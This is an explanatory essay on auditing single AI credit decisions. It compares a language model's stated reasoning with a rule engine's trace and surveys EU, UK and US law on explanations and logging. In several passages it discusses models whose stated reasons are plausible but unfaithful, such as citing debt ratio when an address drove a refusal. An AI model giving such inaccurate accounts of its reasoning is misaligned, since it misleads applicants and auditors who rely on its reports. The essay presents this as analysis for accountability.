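# Auditing AI decisions: a model's stated reasoning compared with the record of a rule-based system

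## What an auditor needs to know about a single decision

Banks, insurers and public bodies use software to decide, or help staff decide, who gets a loan, a payout or a benefit. For decades most of that software applied rules written by people. Organisations now also use large language models, which are programs that have learned from huge collections of text how to continue a piece of text. This lets them read an application and draft a decision on it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes retail banks piloting such models for customer chat, document summaries and analysts' work. It adds that when something goes wrong, the organisation often cannot work out which version was live or who approved its release.

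An auditor examines a decision that someone or something else made, to establish how it came about and whether it should stand. The auditor may be an internal reviewer, a supervisor, or an expert working for a court. A language model can give well-written reasons for its output when asked, but nothing in the way it produces those reasons guarantees that they had anything to do with the output. A rule-based system doesn't produce such explanations, but it can log each step as it runs.

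### Four questions about one refusal

Take an invented applicant for a personal loan. Her monthly income is 3,200, and the lender's file has her monthly debt payments recorded as 1,250. The lender's policy is to refuse anyone whose debt payments exceed 36% of income. Dividing 1,250 by 3,200 gives 39.1%, and the lender refuses the loan. An auditor who looks into this refusal needs answers to four questions:

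1. What went in?
2. What process ran?
3. Why did this outcome follow?
4. Was the outcome right?

The input is often larger than it looks. A rule-based system's input may be just the two figures, but a language model's input is all the text that the lender's software gave it, including the lender's standing instructions and any documents the software fetched and inserted.

Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank that runs a mortgage assistant built on a language model. A customer follows its guidance, and the underwriters later tell the customer that the recommended mortgage was unsuitable. To investigate, the bank's reviewers need to know which version of the model was serving that channel on the day, which prompt templates (the fixed text wrapped around each customer's question) were active, which settings controlled the variety of the answers, and who had approved all this, including any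 emergency fixes. In many organisations, these facts are scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads. The researchers propose an audit trail, which is a time-ordered, tamper-evident record from which an outsider can reconstruct what a system did and who approved it.

An auditor could know the input and process completely and still not know the cause of a decision. Suppose a language model refused our applicant. The auditor has the exact input text, model version and settings, but cannot tell from these whether the debt ratio caused the refusal or something else in the file did, such as her address. One way to find out is a counterfactual test, which involves changing one thing in the input while holding the rest fixed and seeing whether the output changes.

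Whether the outcome was right is a separate question. A lender can refuse someone for a bad reason when a good one was also available, and it can apply its policy correctly to a wrong number. Here the limit is 36% of 3,200, or 1,152. If the file overstates the applicant's debt payments by 98 or more, she was within the limit and the refusal was wrong, even if every step after data entry worked. The policy itself may also be unlawful or foolish, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal that.

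### One decision, an average, and a company's safety practices

Much of what people call AI auditing examines a model's overall performance, which developers and researchers usually measure by its score on a large set of test cases. Say a lender's model reaches the correct outcome in 97 of 100 past loan files. That score is useful to someone choosing a model, but neither a high score nor a low one shows whether the model was right to refuse our applicant. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of research guided by more than 100 experts, that results in tests before release often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, because the tests miss much of the complexity of real tasks.

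An audit of a developer's safety practices has even less to do with a single decision. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These documents set out how a company plans to manage risks as it builds more capable models. A reviewer can check whether a company follows its framework without examining any individual loan files.

In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) survey more than 110 explanation methods. They call an explanation local if it covers a model's behaviour on one data point and global if it covers the general mechanism across all the data. The applicant is owed a local explanation. A global finding, such as that debt ratio has the greatest weight on average in a lender's model, does not show whether debt ratio had any weight in her case.

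### How the two kinds of system reach a result

A rule engine is software that applies written if-then rules to stated facts. Given the applicant's income and debts, it computes the ratio of debts to income, compares it with the limit and returns the outcome the rules specify. Its rule trace is the list of rules, facts and values it went through. A rule engine is normally deterministic, meaning that the same input and the same version give the same output every time.

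A language model contains no such list. Bengio and colleagues explain that developers train a network of simple processing units on an enormous number of examples instead of writing instructions for the task. Whenever the network gets something wrong, a training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units, called weights. What the model has learned about loans is spread across those weights, so nobody can open a file and find the line about debt ratios.

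A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Software splits the input into tokens and feeds them to the model's network, which computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. The software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back in. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a set length.

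The usual conversion from scores to probabilities is

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is a setting called temperature. To see what it does, imagine that the text has got as far as "The application is" and that only two continuations are in play, "refused" with a score of 2 and "approved" with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, "refused" has a probability of 88%. At 2 it has 73%, and at 0.5 it has 98%. So at a temperature of 1, about twelve runs in a hundred on an identical file would go on to approve the loan. An operator can tell the software to take the highest-scoring token every time, which removes this particular lottery, though some other sources of variation remain.

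An auditor can replay a recorded decision by running it again from its stored inputs and settings to see whether the same output returns. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on models that explain themselves, points out that the same model can give different outputs and different explanations each time it runs on the same input. A different answer on replay therefore doesn't show that the first record was false.

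Many current systems write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text produced before the final answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without intermediate text answers "sugar cube". A model with a chain of thought checks a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each line before it settles on coffee beans. I think most auditors would find the wrong answer more instructive, because it came with a justification of every line of the riddle, including an explanation of how a white sugar cube looks dark.

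A chain of thought consists of tokens generated by the same loop as the answer. The network computes each new token from all the earlier ones, so the chain can shape the answer, but whether it did in a given case needs testing. An explanation that a model writes after its answer cannot have shaped that answer. This is a post-hoc explanation, which is any account of a decision that a model, a person or a separate method produces after the decision. Stated reasoning is the wider term for text in which a model describes how it reaches an answer, whether the text comes before or after the answer.

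The auditor may never see the chain of thought itself. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, states in its documentation that the visible thinking text is a summary and "never the raw chain of thought", and that many of its models return no thinking text by default.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The most important distinction for establishing what caused a decision is between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates these two properties, which earlier work had often treated as one.

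An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives a hypothetical example of each. In the first, a model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and cites white blood cell count and serotonin levels. This reassures a physician, but the prediction is actually based on the day of the week of the appointment. In the second, a student asks a model for the value of 5!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5. A faithful explanation would describe what happens inside the network, perhaps the recall of a memorised result, which would not help a student who wants to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120.

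Likewise, if the loan applicant's address drove the refusal but the model's text cites her debt ratio, the text is plausible but unfaithful. A text that cited the address would be faithful, but a loan officer would probably take it for a malfunction. Lyu and colleagues cite experiments, some of them on credit prediction, in which unfaithful explanations could hide a model's reliance on race or gender from its users.

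Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model can make a wrong prediction and explain it faithfully. Such an explanation is useful to an auditor because it exposes the error.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even an experienced reader cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it carefully, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help people work better without being faithful. Their example is a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the outputs with highlighted words, and their results would improve, although the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its output.

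Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a more demanding definition in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They count a chain of thought as faithful only if its steps affect the answer, the answer really depends on the reasoning given, the text leaves out no critical cause, and the reasoning is sound by the standards of the field. They call all four conditions jointly necessary, yet concede that soundness is not strictly required, since a model may reason badly and report this accurately. For auditing, it seems cleaner to assess soundness when asking whether the outcome was right. The completeness condition is milder than it sounds, because a faithful account may skip most of the computation if it keeps the parts that mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, arguing that any readable explanation simplifies and will therefore fail somewhere.

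Barez and colleagues discuss the view that a sensible justification for a correct answer helps an expert check that answer, even if the justification doesn't describe how the model reached it. Here, anyone can verify that 1,250 is more than 36% of 3,200, which helps settle whether the refusal was right under the lender's policy. But this check doesn't show what caused the refusal, and the same cause can affect other applicants. If the address caused this refusal, the next applicant from the same street may be refused even with a ratio of 20%.

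A related objection is that people rationalise too, and we do not inspect a loan officer's brain. Barez and colleagues reply that we can cross-examine people in critical roles against documents and other direct evidence, whereas users often accept a chain of thought without checking it. Their survey of 1,000 recent research papers on chain of thought gives some support to the claim about users. They classed 217 of the papers as relying on the chain being a true account of the model's computation, either for a method or for a safety argument. In law and finance the count was 3 of 13, too few papers to say much about those fields.

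### Two records of the same refusal

Suppose now that the lender hands over one of two records. The first is a paragraph written by a language model:

> The application is refused. The applicant's monthly debt payments of 1,250 are about 39% of her monthly income of 3,200, above the 36% limit. Together, her existing commitments leave her too little income for another repayment.

The other is a rule trace of four lines:

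```
FACT    monthly_income = 3200; monthly_debt_payments = 1250
RULE 1  debt_ratio = monthly_debt_payments / monthly_income = 39.1%
RULE 2  debt_ratio > 36% : TRUE
RESULT  refuse
```

The paragraph is plausible, and its arithmetic is correct. It could serve almost unchanged as a reason notice, the statement of reasons sent to the person a decision affects (in US credit law, the adverse action notice). But an auditor cannot tell from it what else was in the model's input, which version ran and with what settings, whether a second run would have approved the loan, or whether the model wrote the paragraph before or after the decision. The auditor also has no evidence for the paragraph's claim about what caused the decision. That claim is slightly ambiguous, because the last sentence doesn't make clear whether the limit or some broader impression determined the outcome.

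With the trace, the auditor can redo by hand each step from the two figures to the refusal. There are good grounds for treating the trace as the cause of the refusal, provided that the engine ran these rules and the lender sent out the engine's result as its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg would want that checked, since they regard any claim that a system is interpretable by design as unproven until tested. The trace's four lines do not include a version number, the name of whoever approved the rules, or the reason for setting the limit at 36%. They also do not show whether a clerk, a credit bureau or other software supplied the figure of 1,250. Neither record can confirm that figure, so the auditor has to check it against the applicant's actual debts.

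## What European and UK law lets people and regulators demand

The refused applicant can ask her lender for anything in the file, including the model's paragraph and the rule trace, but what the lender must give her depends on where she lives. In the European Union, her main rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives the person whom the data describe (the data subject) rights against the organisation that decides why and how to use those data (the controller). The EU's AI Act adds duties for some of the software that lenders use. The UK started from the same data protection law but loosened its rules on automated decisions in February 2026.

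### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A controller may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

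Under Article 15(1)(h), someone who has faced such a decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the decision's significance and likely consequences. Both articles apply whatever the kind of software, so a lender whose rule engine refuses loans without human review falls under Article 22, as does one that leaves the decision to a language model.

It is less obvious who made a decision when one organisation calculates a score and another refuses the loan. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which gives binding interpretations of EU law, dealt with this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some of it.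 SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business customers made the decisions.

The Court held that "decision" is broad enough to include SCHUFA's score itself, and that the scoring was plainly automated. The score also significantly affected OQ, because the German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is insufficient. So where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is already an automated decision, which Article 22 prohibits unless an exception applies. The prohibition holds even if the person never invokes it.

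The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to give OQ an explanation, and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to give her one. The same gap can arise when a lender buys recommendations from a firm that runs a language model. The Court's reasoning seems to extend to such a firm if it is itself a controller and lenders nearly always follow its recommendations, though the Court considered only credit scores.

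### The ten-euro phone contract

SCHUFA settled when the right to an explanation arises, but not what the explanation must contain. That question reached the CJEU in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile operator had refused to enter into or extend a phone contract worth 10 euros a month with a woman the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The case arose from her attempt to find out why.

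CK first went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, citing trade secrecy. It had told CK that it had "given equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. In October 2019 the court found that this explanation didn't let her understand how D&B had arrived at her score, and that D&B had breached the GDPR. The decision became final, but the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, declined to do so because it considered that D&B had already provided enough information, although D&B had added nothing since the ruling.

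CK then sued in the Administrative Court of Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what D&B had to disclose. The expert said D&B had to disclose at least the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had produced with the same calculation rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this.

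The Vienna court also saw clear signs that D&B's information was false. D&B had given CK a score showing very good credit standing, yet the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to afford 10 euros a month, so even a clear explanation of the disclosed score would not have explained the refusal. The court therefore asked the CJEU whether information is "meaningful" only if its recipient can tell whether the decision was based on it.

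The CJEU held in paragraphs 57 to 66 of its judgment that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result in their case. Even if the operations are complex, the controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, so that they can understand which of their data it used.

The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, which rules out most of the expert's approach. The requirement also limits the use of rule traces as explanations. The applicant could follow the four-line trace of the loan refusal with a little help, but a trace of three hundred rules would not be an adequate explanation if the lender simply sent it to her.

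For profiling like D&B's, the Court suggested that a national court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. The loan applicant's lender could tell her that, on the same income, monthly debt payments of 1,152 or less would have been within its limit. (Wording such statements is a craft of its own, which a later section covers.)

On the two conflicting scores, the Court held that if D&B had withheld the credit profile it actually supplied to the operator, CK could use her right of access to obtain it. D&B also had to explain how it had reached that result and why the result differed from the one it attributed to equal weighting.

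The Court did not give CK a way to check D&B's explanation. It held that the explanation must concern what D&B actually applied, and that she could check the accuracy of her personal data under another part of Article 15. Checking whether an explanation is true therefore falls largely to people who can get more information from the controller. Data protection authorities can do so under Article 58 of the GDPR, which lets them obtain all the information they need for their tasks.

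Trade secrets do not block this route. Under paragraphs 74 to 76, a controller that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access that would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a provision. An expert working for a regulator or court could use the same route to obtain a lender's thresholds, its written rules or the standing instructions it gives to a language model.

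The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) suggests that controllers can reduce this risk by preparing a simple explanation of the process and the data, so that they need not disclose the technical material. This is sensible advice if the explanation is true, but a regulator that accepted the explanation without checking it could easily repeat the City Council of Vienna's mistake.

### What "actually applied" could mean for a language model

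The judgment is about credit scoring, so its implications for language models have to be inferred. Suppose a lender lets a model decide on loans and sends each applicant the model's stated reasons. If an applicant was refused because of her address but the stated reasons cite her debt ratio, the lender has told her about a principle that the system did not apply. D&B's "equal weighting" similarly did not match the processing behind the refusal. On this strict reading, a lender may use the model's stated reasoning as its explanation only if it has evidence that the reasoning is faithful. Article 5(2) of the GDPR supports this reading by requiring controllers to demonstrate that they process data lawfully, fairly and transparently.

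The ruling can be read more narrowly. The Court required a simple explanation of the procedure and principles, and cited official guidelines under which a controller need not give a complex explanation of its algorithms. In CK's case, D&B had disclosed one rating while the operator had acted on another, a much cruder mismatch than one between a model's text and the computation inside its network. A lender could therefore tell the applicant that a language model compared her application and credit file with the lender's policy and recommended refusal, and that it would have recommended approval if her debts had been lower. All of this could be true without anyone knowing what happened inside the network. Arthur Cox's advice also supports this reading.

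The narrower reading seems right about how deep an explanation must go, because nothing in the judgment suggests that a lender has to trace causes through a model's weights. But a false reason is still unacceptable. Under the guidelines the Court cited, controllers should tell people the rationale or the criteria behind a decision, and the Court said the right to an explanation is meant to let people contest the decision effectively. Someone who was refused a loan because of her address can't contest that if the lender tells her only about her debts. On either reading, then, the lender should give only reasons it can support from its records or from tests.

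For example, a lender can calculate how changed data would have changed the result if it uses a rule engine. If it uses a language model, it has to run counterfactual tests, because the model's own claim about what would have happened is just more stated reasoning. The model may also give different answers to the same input, so the tests may show only that the changed data makes approval more likely.

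Neither Article 15 nor Article 22 requires a system to be deterministic. But if the lender's software drew the answer at random from the model's probabilities, chance was part of the procedure actually applied. On the strict reading, an applicant who was refused on a file that usually leads to approval has a fair claim to know that chance played a part.

It is also unclear what it means for a language model to "use" an item of data. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the case, states that people must be able to understand which of their data the controller used and how. A language model processes everything in its input, so in one sense it uses every item in the applicant's file, including her address. A lender could therefore truthfully list the entire file, but the applicant would learn almost nothing about why she was refused.

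### The AI Act, article by article

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems themselves, whereas the GDPR regulates the use of personal data. The Act's heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, many of which are listed in its Annex III. These include systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. The Act divides the duties between providers, who develop a system or put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use it. A lender that builds its own credit tool on a bought-in language model may be both.

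The Act probably does not cover a rule engine that applies a 36% limit, but it does cover a language model doing the same job. Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, an AI system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, includes "symbolic AI" and expert systems in its codes for the kinds of AI that assessment bodies may examine.

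Six articles matter most to someone auditing a single decision:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Who can invoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | A system that can record events automatically | Market surveillance authority |
| 13 | Provider | Instructions, and enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output | Market surveillance authority |
| 14 | Provider | A design that lets people oversee and override the system | Market surveillance authority |
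| 19 | Provider | Keeping the logs under its control | Market surveillance authority |
| 26 | Deployer | Competent human overseers, monitoring, and keeping the logs under its control | Market surveillance authority |
| 86 | Deployer | An explanation of an individual decision | The affected person |

Market surveillance authorities are the national regulators that enforce the Act, and for banks the authority is normally the financial supervisor. Under Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain documentation through these authorities when they need it for their work. The refused applicant can complain to a market surveillance authority, but none of the first five articles entitles her to see a log.

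None of the six articles requires determinism. Article 12 comes closest to requiring reconstructable decisions, since it aims at "traceability", but a provider can log an output without being able to reproduce it. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the purposes that the logs must serve. These are to help identify situations where the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, and to support monitoring once the system is on the market and in operation. They don't include explaining why a particular person was refused.

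The Act also gives no specific guidance on which data to record, as appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out. Article 12 does contain one detailed list, which includes the period of each use and the identity of the people who verified the results, but it applies only to remote biometric identification. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance page, presents a version of that list as the minimum for high-risk systems in general, so readers should be careful with such guides.

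*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual technical logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps, model versions and errors do not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI work together, because they miss the unclear roles, delegation and weak oversight behind many serious failures. This is a demanding interpretation, since the article requires only traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. Still, if a lender's clerks approve refusals drafted by a model, a log that omits what the clerks did can't show that anyone reviewed a draft.

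Article 19, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, requires providers to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires. Both court cases lasted far longer than six months. OQ complained to the regulator in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. CK's case took more than five years to get from the Austrian ruling of 2019 to the CJEU's judgment. A lender that deletes its logs after six months may have none to produce when a dispute reaches court, but the GDPR also forbids it to keep personal data longer than necessary.

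Articles 13 and 14 bear more directly on whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities for providing information relevant to explaining its output, so a system without such capabilities does not obviously breach it. Article 14 requires that human overseers be able to interpret the output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. It doesn't require anyone to test whether stated reasoning is faithful. One could argue that an overseer who believes unfaithful reasons is not interpreting the output correctly, but a provider could plausibly comply by warning deployers that the reasons may be unfaithful.

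Article 86 is the only one of the six that the applicant can invoke herself. In the wording reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, it lets her demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than the critical infrastructure systems in point 2. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

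Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person took part, as agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes. If a loan officer refuses an application after reading a model's recommendation, the lender must still give an explanation. Shortly before the Act was adopted, an AlgoSoc commentary conceded that the right would add questionable value if the GDPR already contained a right to an explanation, but argued that it could still be useful. The CJEU has since confirmed the GDPR right, and Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Article 86 is therefore likely to be used mainly for decisions with some real human involvement.

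It is unsettled whether an explanation under Article 86 must be faithful. The article refers to the main elements of the decision, and if a loan officer made the decision, these may be the officer's reasons rather than the model's. The European consumer organisation BEUC insists in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. The CJEU drew the "actually applied" standard from a very similar purpose in the GDPR, so it might well read the same standard into Article 86 in a future ruling, although the article contains no such words.

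### Dates, standards and a proposed change to the GDPR

The 2026 amendment postponed most of these duties. Articles 12, 13, 14, 19 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III, including those for credit assessment. For AI in products covered by EU product safety law, they apply from 2 August 2028. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter of the Act. That article has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, so the right already exists in law.

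Article 86 may be of little use before December 2027, because almost all of Article 6, which determines whether a system counts as high-risk, has been postponed. An applicant's lawyer could reply that Article 86 refers directly to systems listed in Annex III, which anyone can already read, and that the legislature kept Article 86's date when it moved others. Article 111 is a harder problem for the applicant. As amended, it applies the whole Act to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed duties begin only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. A lender could argue that this clause excludes today's credit systems from Article 86 altogether.

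The recital explaining this exemption gives no example of a significant change, so it's unclear whether replacing a system's language model with a newer version would end the exemption. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

One reason for the delay was that technical standards, which would tell providers in detail how to meet duties such as logging, were late. In the July 2026 amendment, the European Union still described their preparation as delayed. The European Commission must also issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, whose subjects include logging, transparency and human oversight. Until the standards and guidelines are available, providers have to judge for themselves what traceability requires, and auditors can't treat any particular list of fields as the legal minimum.

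The amendment does not affect the GDPR, but in November 2025 the Commission separately proposed rewording Article 22. Under that proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make it easier for lenders to automate decisions, but it would not itself remove the right to an explanation in Article 15(1)(h). Anyone who relies on Article 22 should check the proposal's current status.

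### The United Kingdom since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR in domestic law as the UK GDPR when it left the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox reports in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, so an auditor has to establish the date of a decision before choosing the test to apply.

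The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has described the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. A UK lender can now generally automate a refusal without relying on one of the old exceptions. But it must tell the applicant about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

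These safeguards apply to significant decisions with "no meaningful human involvement". If a language model drafts refusals and a clerk approves each one within seconds, the clerk is hardly involved in a meaningful way. It is less clear whether the involvement is meaningful if the clerk carefully reads the model's reasons but never opens the applicant's file. If those reasons are unfaithful, the clerk has reviewed an argument for the refusal without seeing what caused it. A cautious lender would want its reviewers to look at the underlying evidence and would want a record showing that they sometimes disagree with the model. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the parallel provision for law enforcement, adds that anyone assessing human involvement must consider how far profiling produced the decision.

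Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* points out that the rules remain stricter for special category data, which include information about health and ethnic origin. A lender that gives a language model whole documents could trigger these stricter rules unintentionally. If an applicant explains in a letter that she missed payments because she was ill, the model processes health data that a rule engine working from two figures would never have received.

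UK law has no direct equivalent of Article 86 of the AI Act. Because the CJEU ruled in SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria after the end of 2020, those rulings do not bind UK courts, though the courts may take them into account. A UK applicant can therefore cite the "actually applied" standard, but a court may not adopt it.

On 31 March 2026, the ICO updated its draft guidance for the new law. The draft, which includes *What is ADM?* (2026), covers how to tell whether a decision falls under Article 22A, when restrictions apply and which safeguards an organisation needs. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* notes that the responses will inform the final version.

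## What US law, bank supervisors and auditors can demand

Since the 1970s, US law has given people who are refused a loan the right to be told why. The right comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law against discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, which sets out how lenders must comply with it. Bank supervisors can see far more of a lender's records than an applicant can, but the guidance on models and AI that the federal banking agencies published in 2026 doesn't bind banks.

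### The principal reasons for a refusal

A lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must send her an adverse action notice that either gives its reasons or tells her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. Under Regulation B, it is not enough to say that she didn't meet the lender's internal standards or that her credit score was too low.

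The lender could probably satisfy Regulation B by telling the applicant with monthly debt payments of 1,250 that she has "excessive obligations in relation to income", a phrase from the regulation's sample form. The official commentary doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so the notice need not mention the 36% limit. The CJEU required more in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, where the controller also had to explain its procedure.

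The commentary is stricter about accuracy, and the reasons must describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If the lender refused the applicant because of her address but the notice cites her debts, the notice is wrong, even though her debts did exceed the limit. A lender that copies a language model's stated reasoning into its notices therefore needs some evidence that the reasoning is faithful.

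Whose reasons count is less clear when a person and a model both took part in the decision. Under the commentary, the reasons given for a scoring system's decision must be factors that the system scored, and the reasons given for a human judgement must be factors in the applicant's record that the decision-maker actually reviewed. A language model fits neither description well, since it processes the whole file without scoring each factor separately. If a loan officer makes the final decision after reading a model's draft, the lender could argue that only the officer's reasons matter. That argument is much weaker if the officer never opened the file and so never reviewed the applicant's record.

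A rule engine makes the lender's task easier. When one negative factor automatically leads to refusal, the commentary requires the lender to name that factor, and the rule trace identifies it.

Regulation B also requires lenders to keep the application, the recorded information they used to evaluate it and the notice, generally for 25 months after notifying a consumer of the decision. This rule probably covers the documents that a lender's software gave to a language model. It is harder to argue that the rule covers the standing instructions or the model's version number. An applicant generally has five years to sue under ECOA, so a lender that deletes everything after 25 months could face a claim without the records to answer it. An applicant who sues in time can request whatever the lender still has through the ordinary court process for obtaining documents.

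A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), helps applicants correct inaccurate data. A lender that relied on a credit report must name the agency that supplied it and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute errors. She could therefore challenge the figure of 1,250. ECOA's notice duty covers only creditors, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2023) pointed out that FCRA's covers anyone who takes adverse action based on a consumer report, including employers, landlords and insurers. The FCRA notice must also state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the reasons for it, whereas under SCHUFA an agency's score can itself be the decision.

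### The withdrawn circulars and the new Regulation B

In May 2022 the CFPB, the federal regulator that writes Regulation B, published circular 2022-03, which confirmed that lenders owe applicants specific reasons even if they use complex algorithms. Circular 2023-03, published in September 2023, stated that a lender that ticks reasons on the sample form's checklist complies only if those reasons are specific and indicate the principal grounds for the refusal.

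The CFPB withdrew both circulars from 12 May 2025 in a notice in the Federal Register (2025), though secondary sources disagree on whether they still stand. *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, counts 67 withdrawn documents in all. The CFPB called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but said that it would not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviewed them.

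The notice gives little reason to think that the circulars were wrong, because the CFPB did not specifically criticise either circular on adverse action. Its main argument was that guidance should exist only where it is necessary and reduces the burden of compliance. In a footnote, the CFPB did criticise another withdrawn document, an advisory opinion about fees for account information, so NCLC's summary is slightly overstated in saying that the notice questions none of them.

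The duty to give specific and accurate reasons remains in force, because it never depended on the circulars. An applicant's lawyer can still use the circulars' reasoning, but can't present it as the CFPB's current position. The practical loss is in enforcement, because the CFPB announced in the same notice that it was cutting this work back to what statute requires. It pointed to other federal regulators and the states, whose powers overlap with its own.

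The CFPB then amended Regulation B. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the final rule is dated 22 April 2026 and takes effect on 21 July 2026. It removes the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking policy could be unlawful because it harmed a protected group more than others. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of these changes concerns the notice of reasons. NCLC reports that a lawsuit pending in the District of Columbia seeks to overturn the rule.

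The end of the effects test matters when a lender refuses an applicant because of her address, since addresses can stand in for ethnic origin. Under the old regulation, she could have challenged the use of addresses by showing its effect on a protected group, but the new text requires her to show that the lender treated her differently because of her ethnic origin, which is hard for an outsider to prove. The lender must still name her address in the notice if it was a principal reason for the refusal.

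### What the 2026 model risk guidance leaves out

Bank supervisors reviewing the same refusal want to know whether the bank controls its model risk, which is the risk that its models are wrong or that its staff misuse them. For fifteen years the main US guidance on model risk was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, issued in April 2011. It called for documentation detailed enough that someone unfamiliar with a model could understand how it worked, what it assumed and what its limits were.

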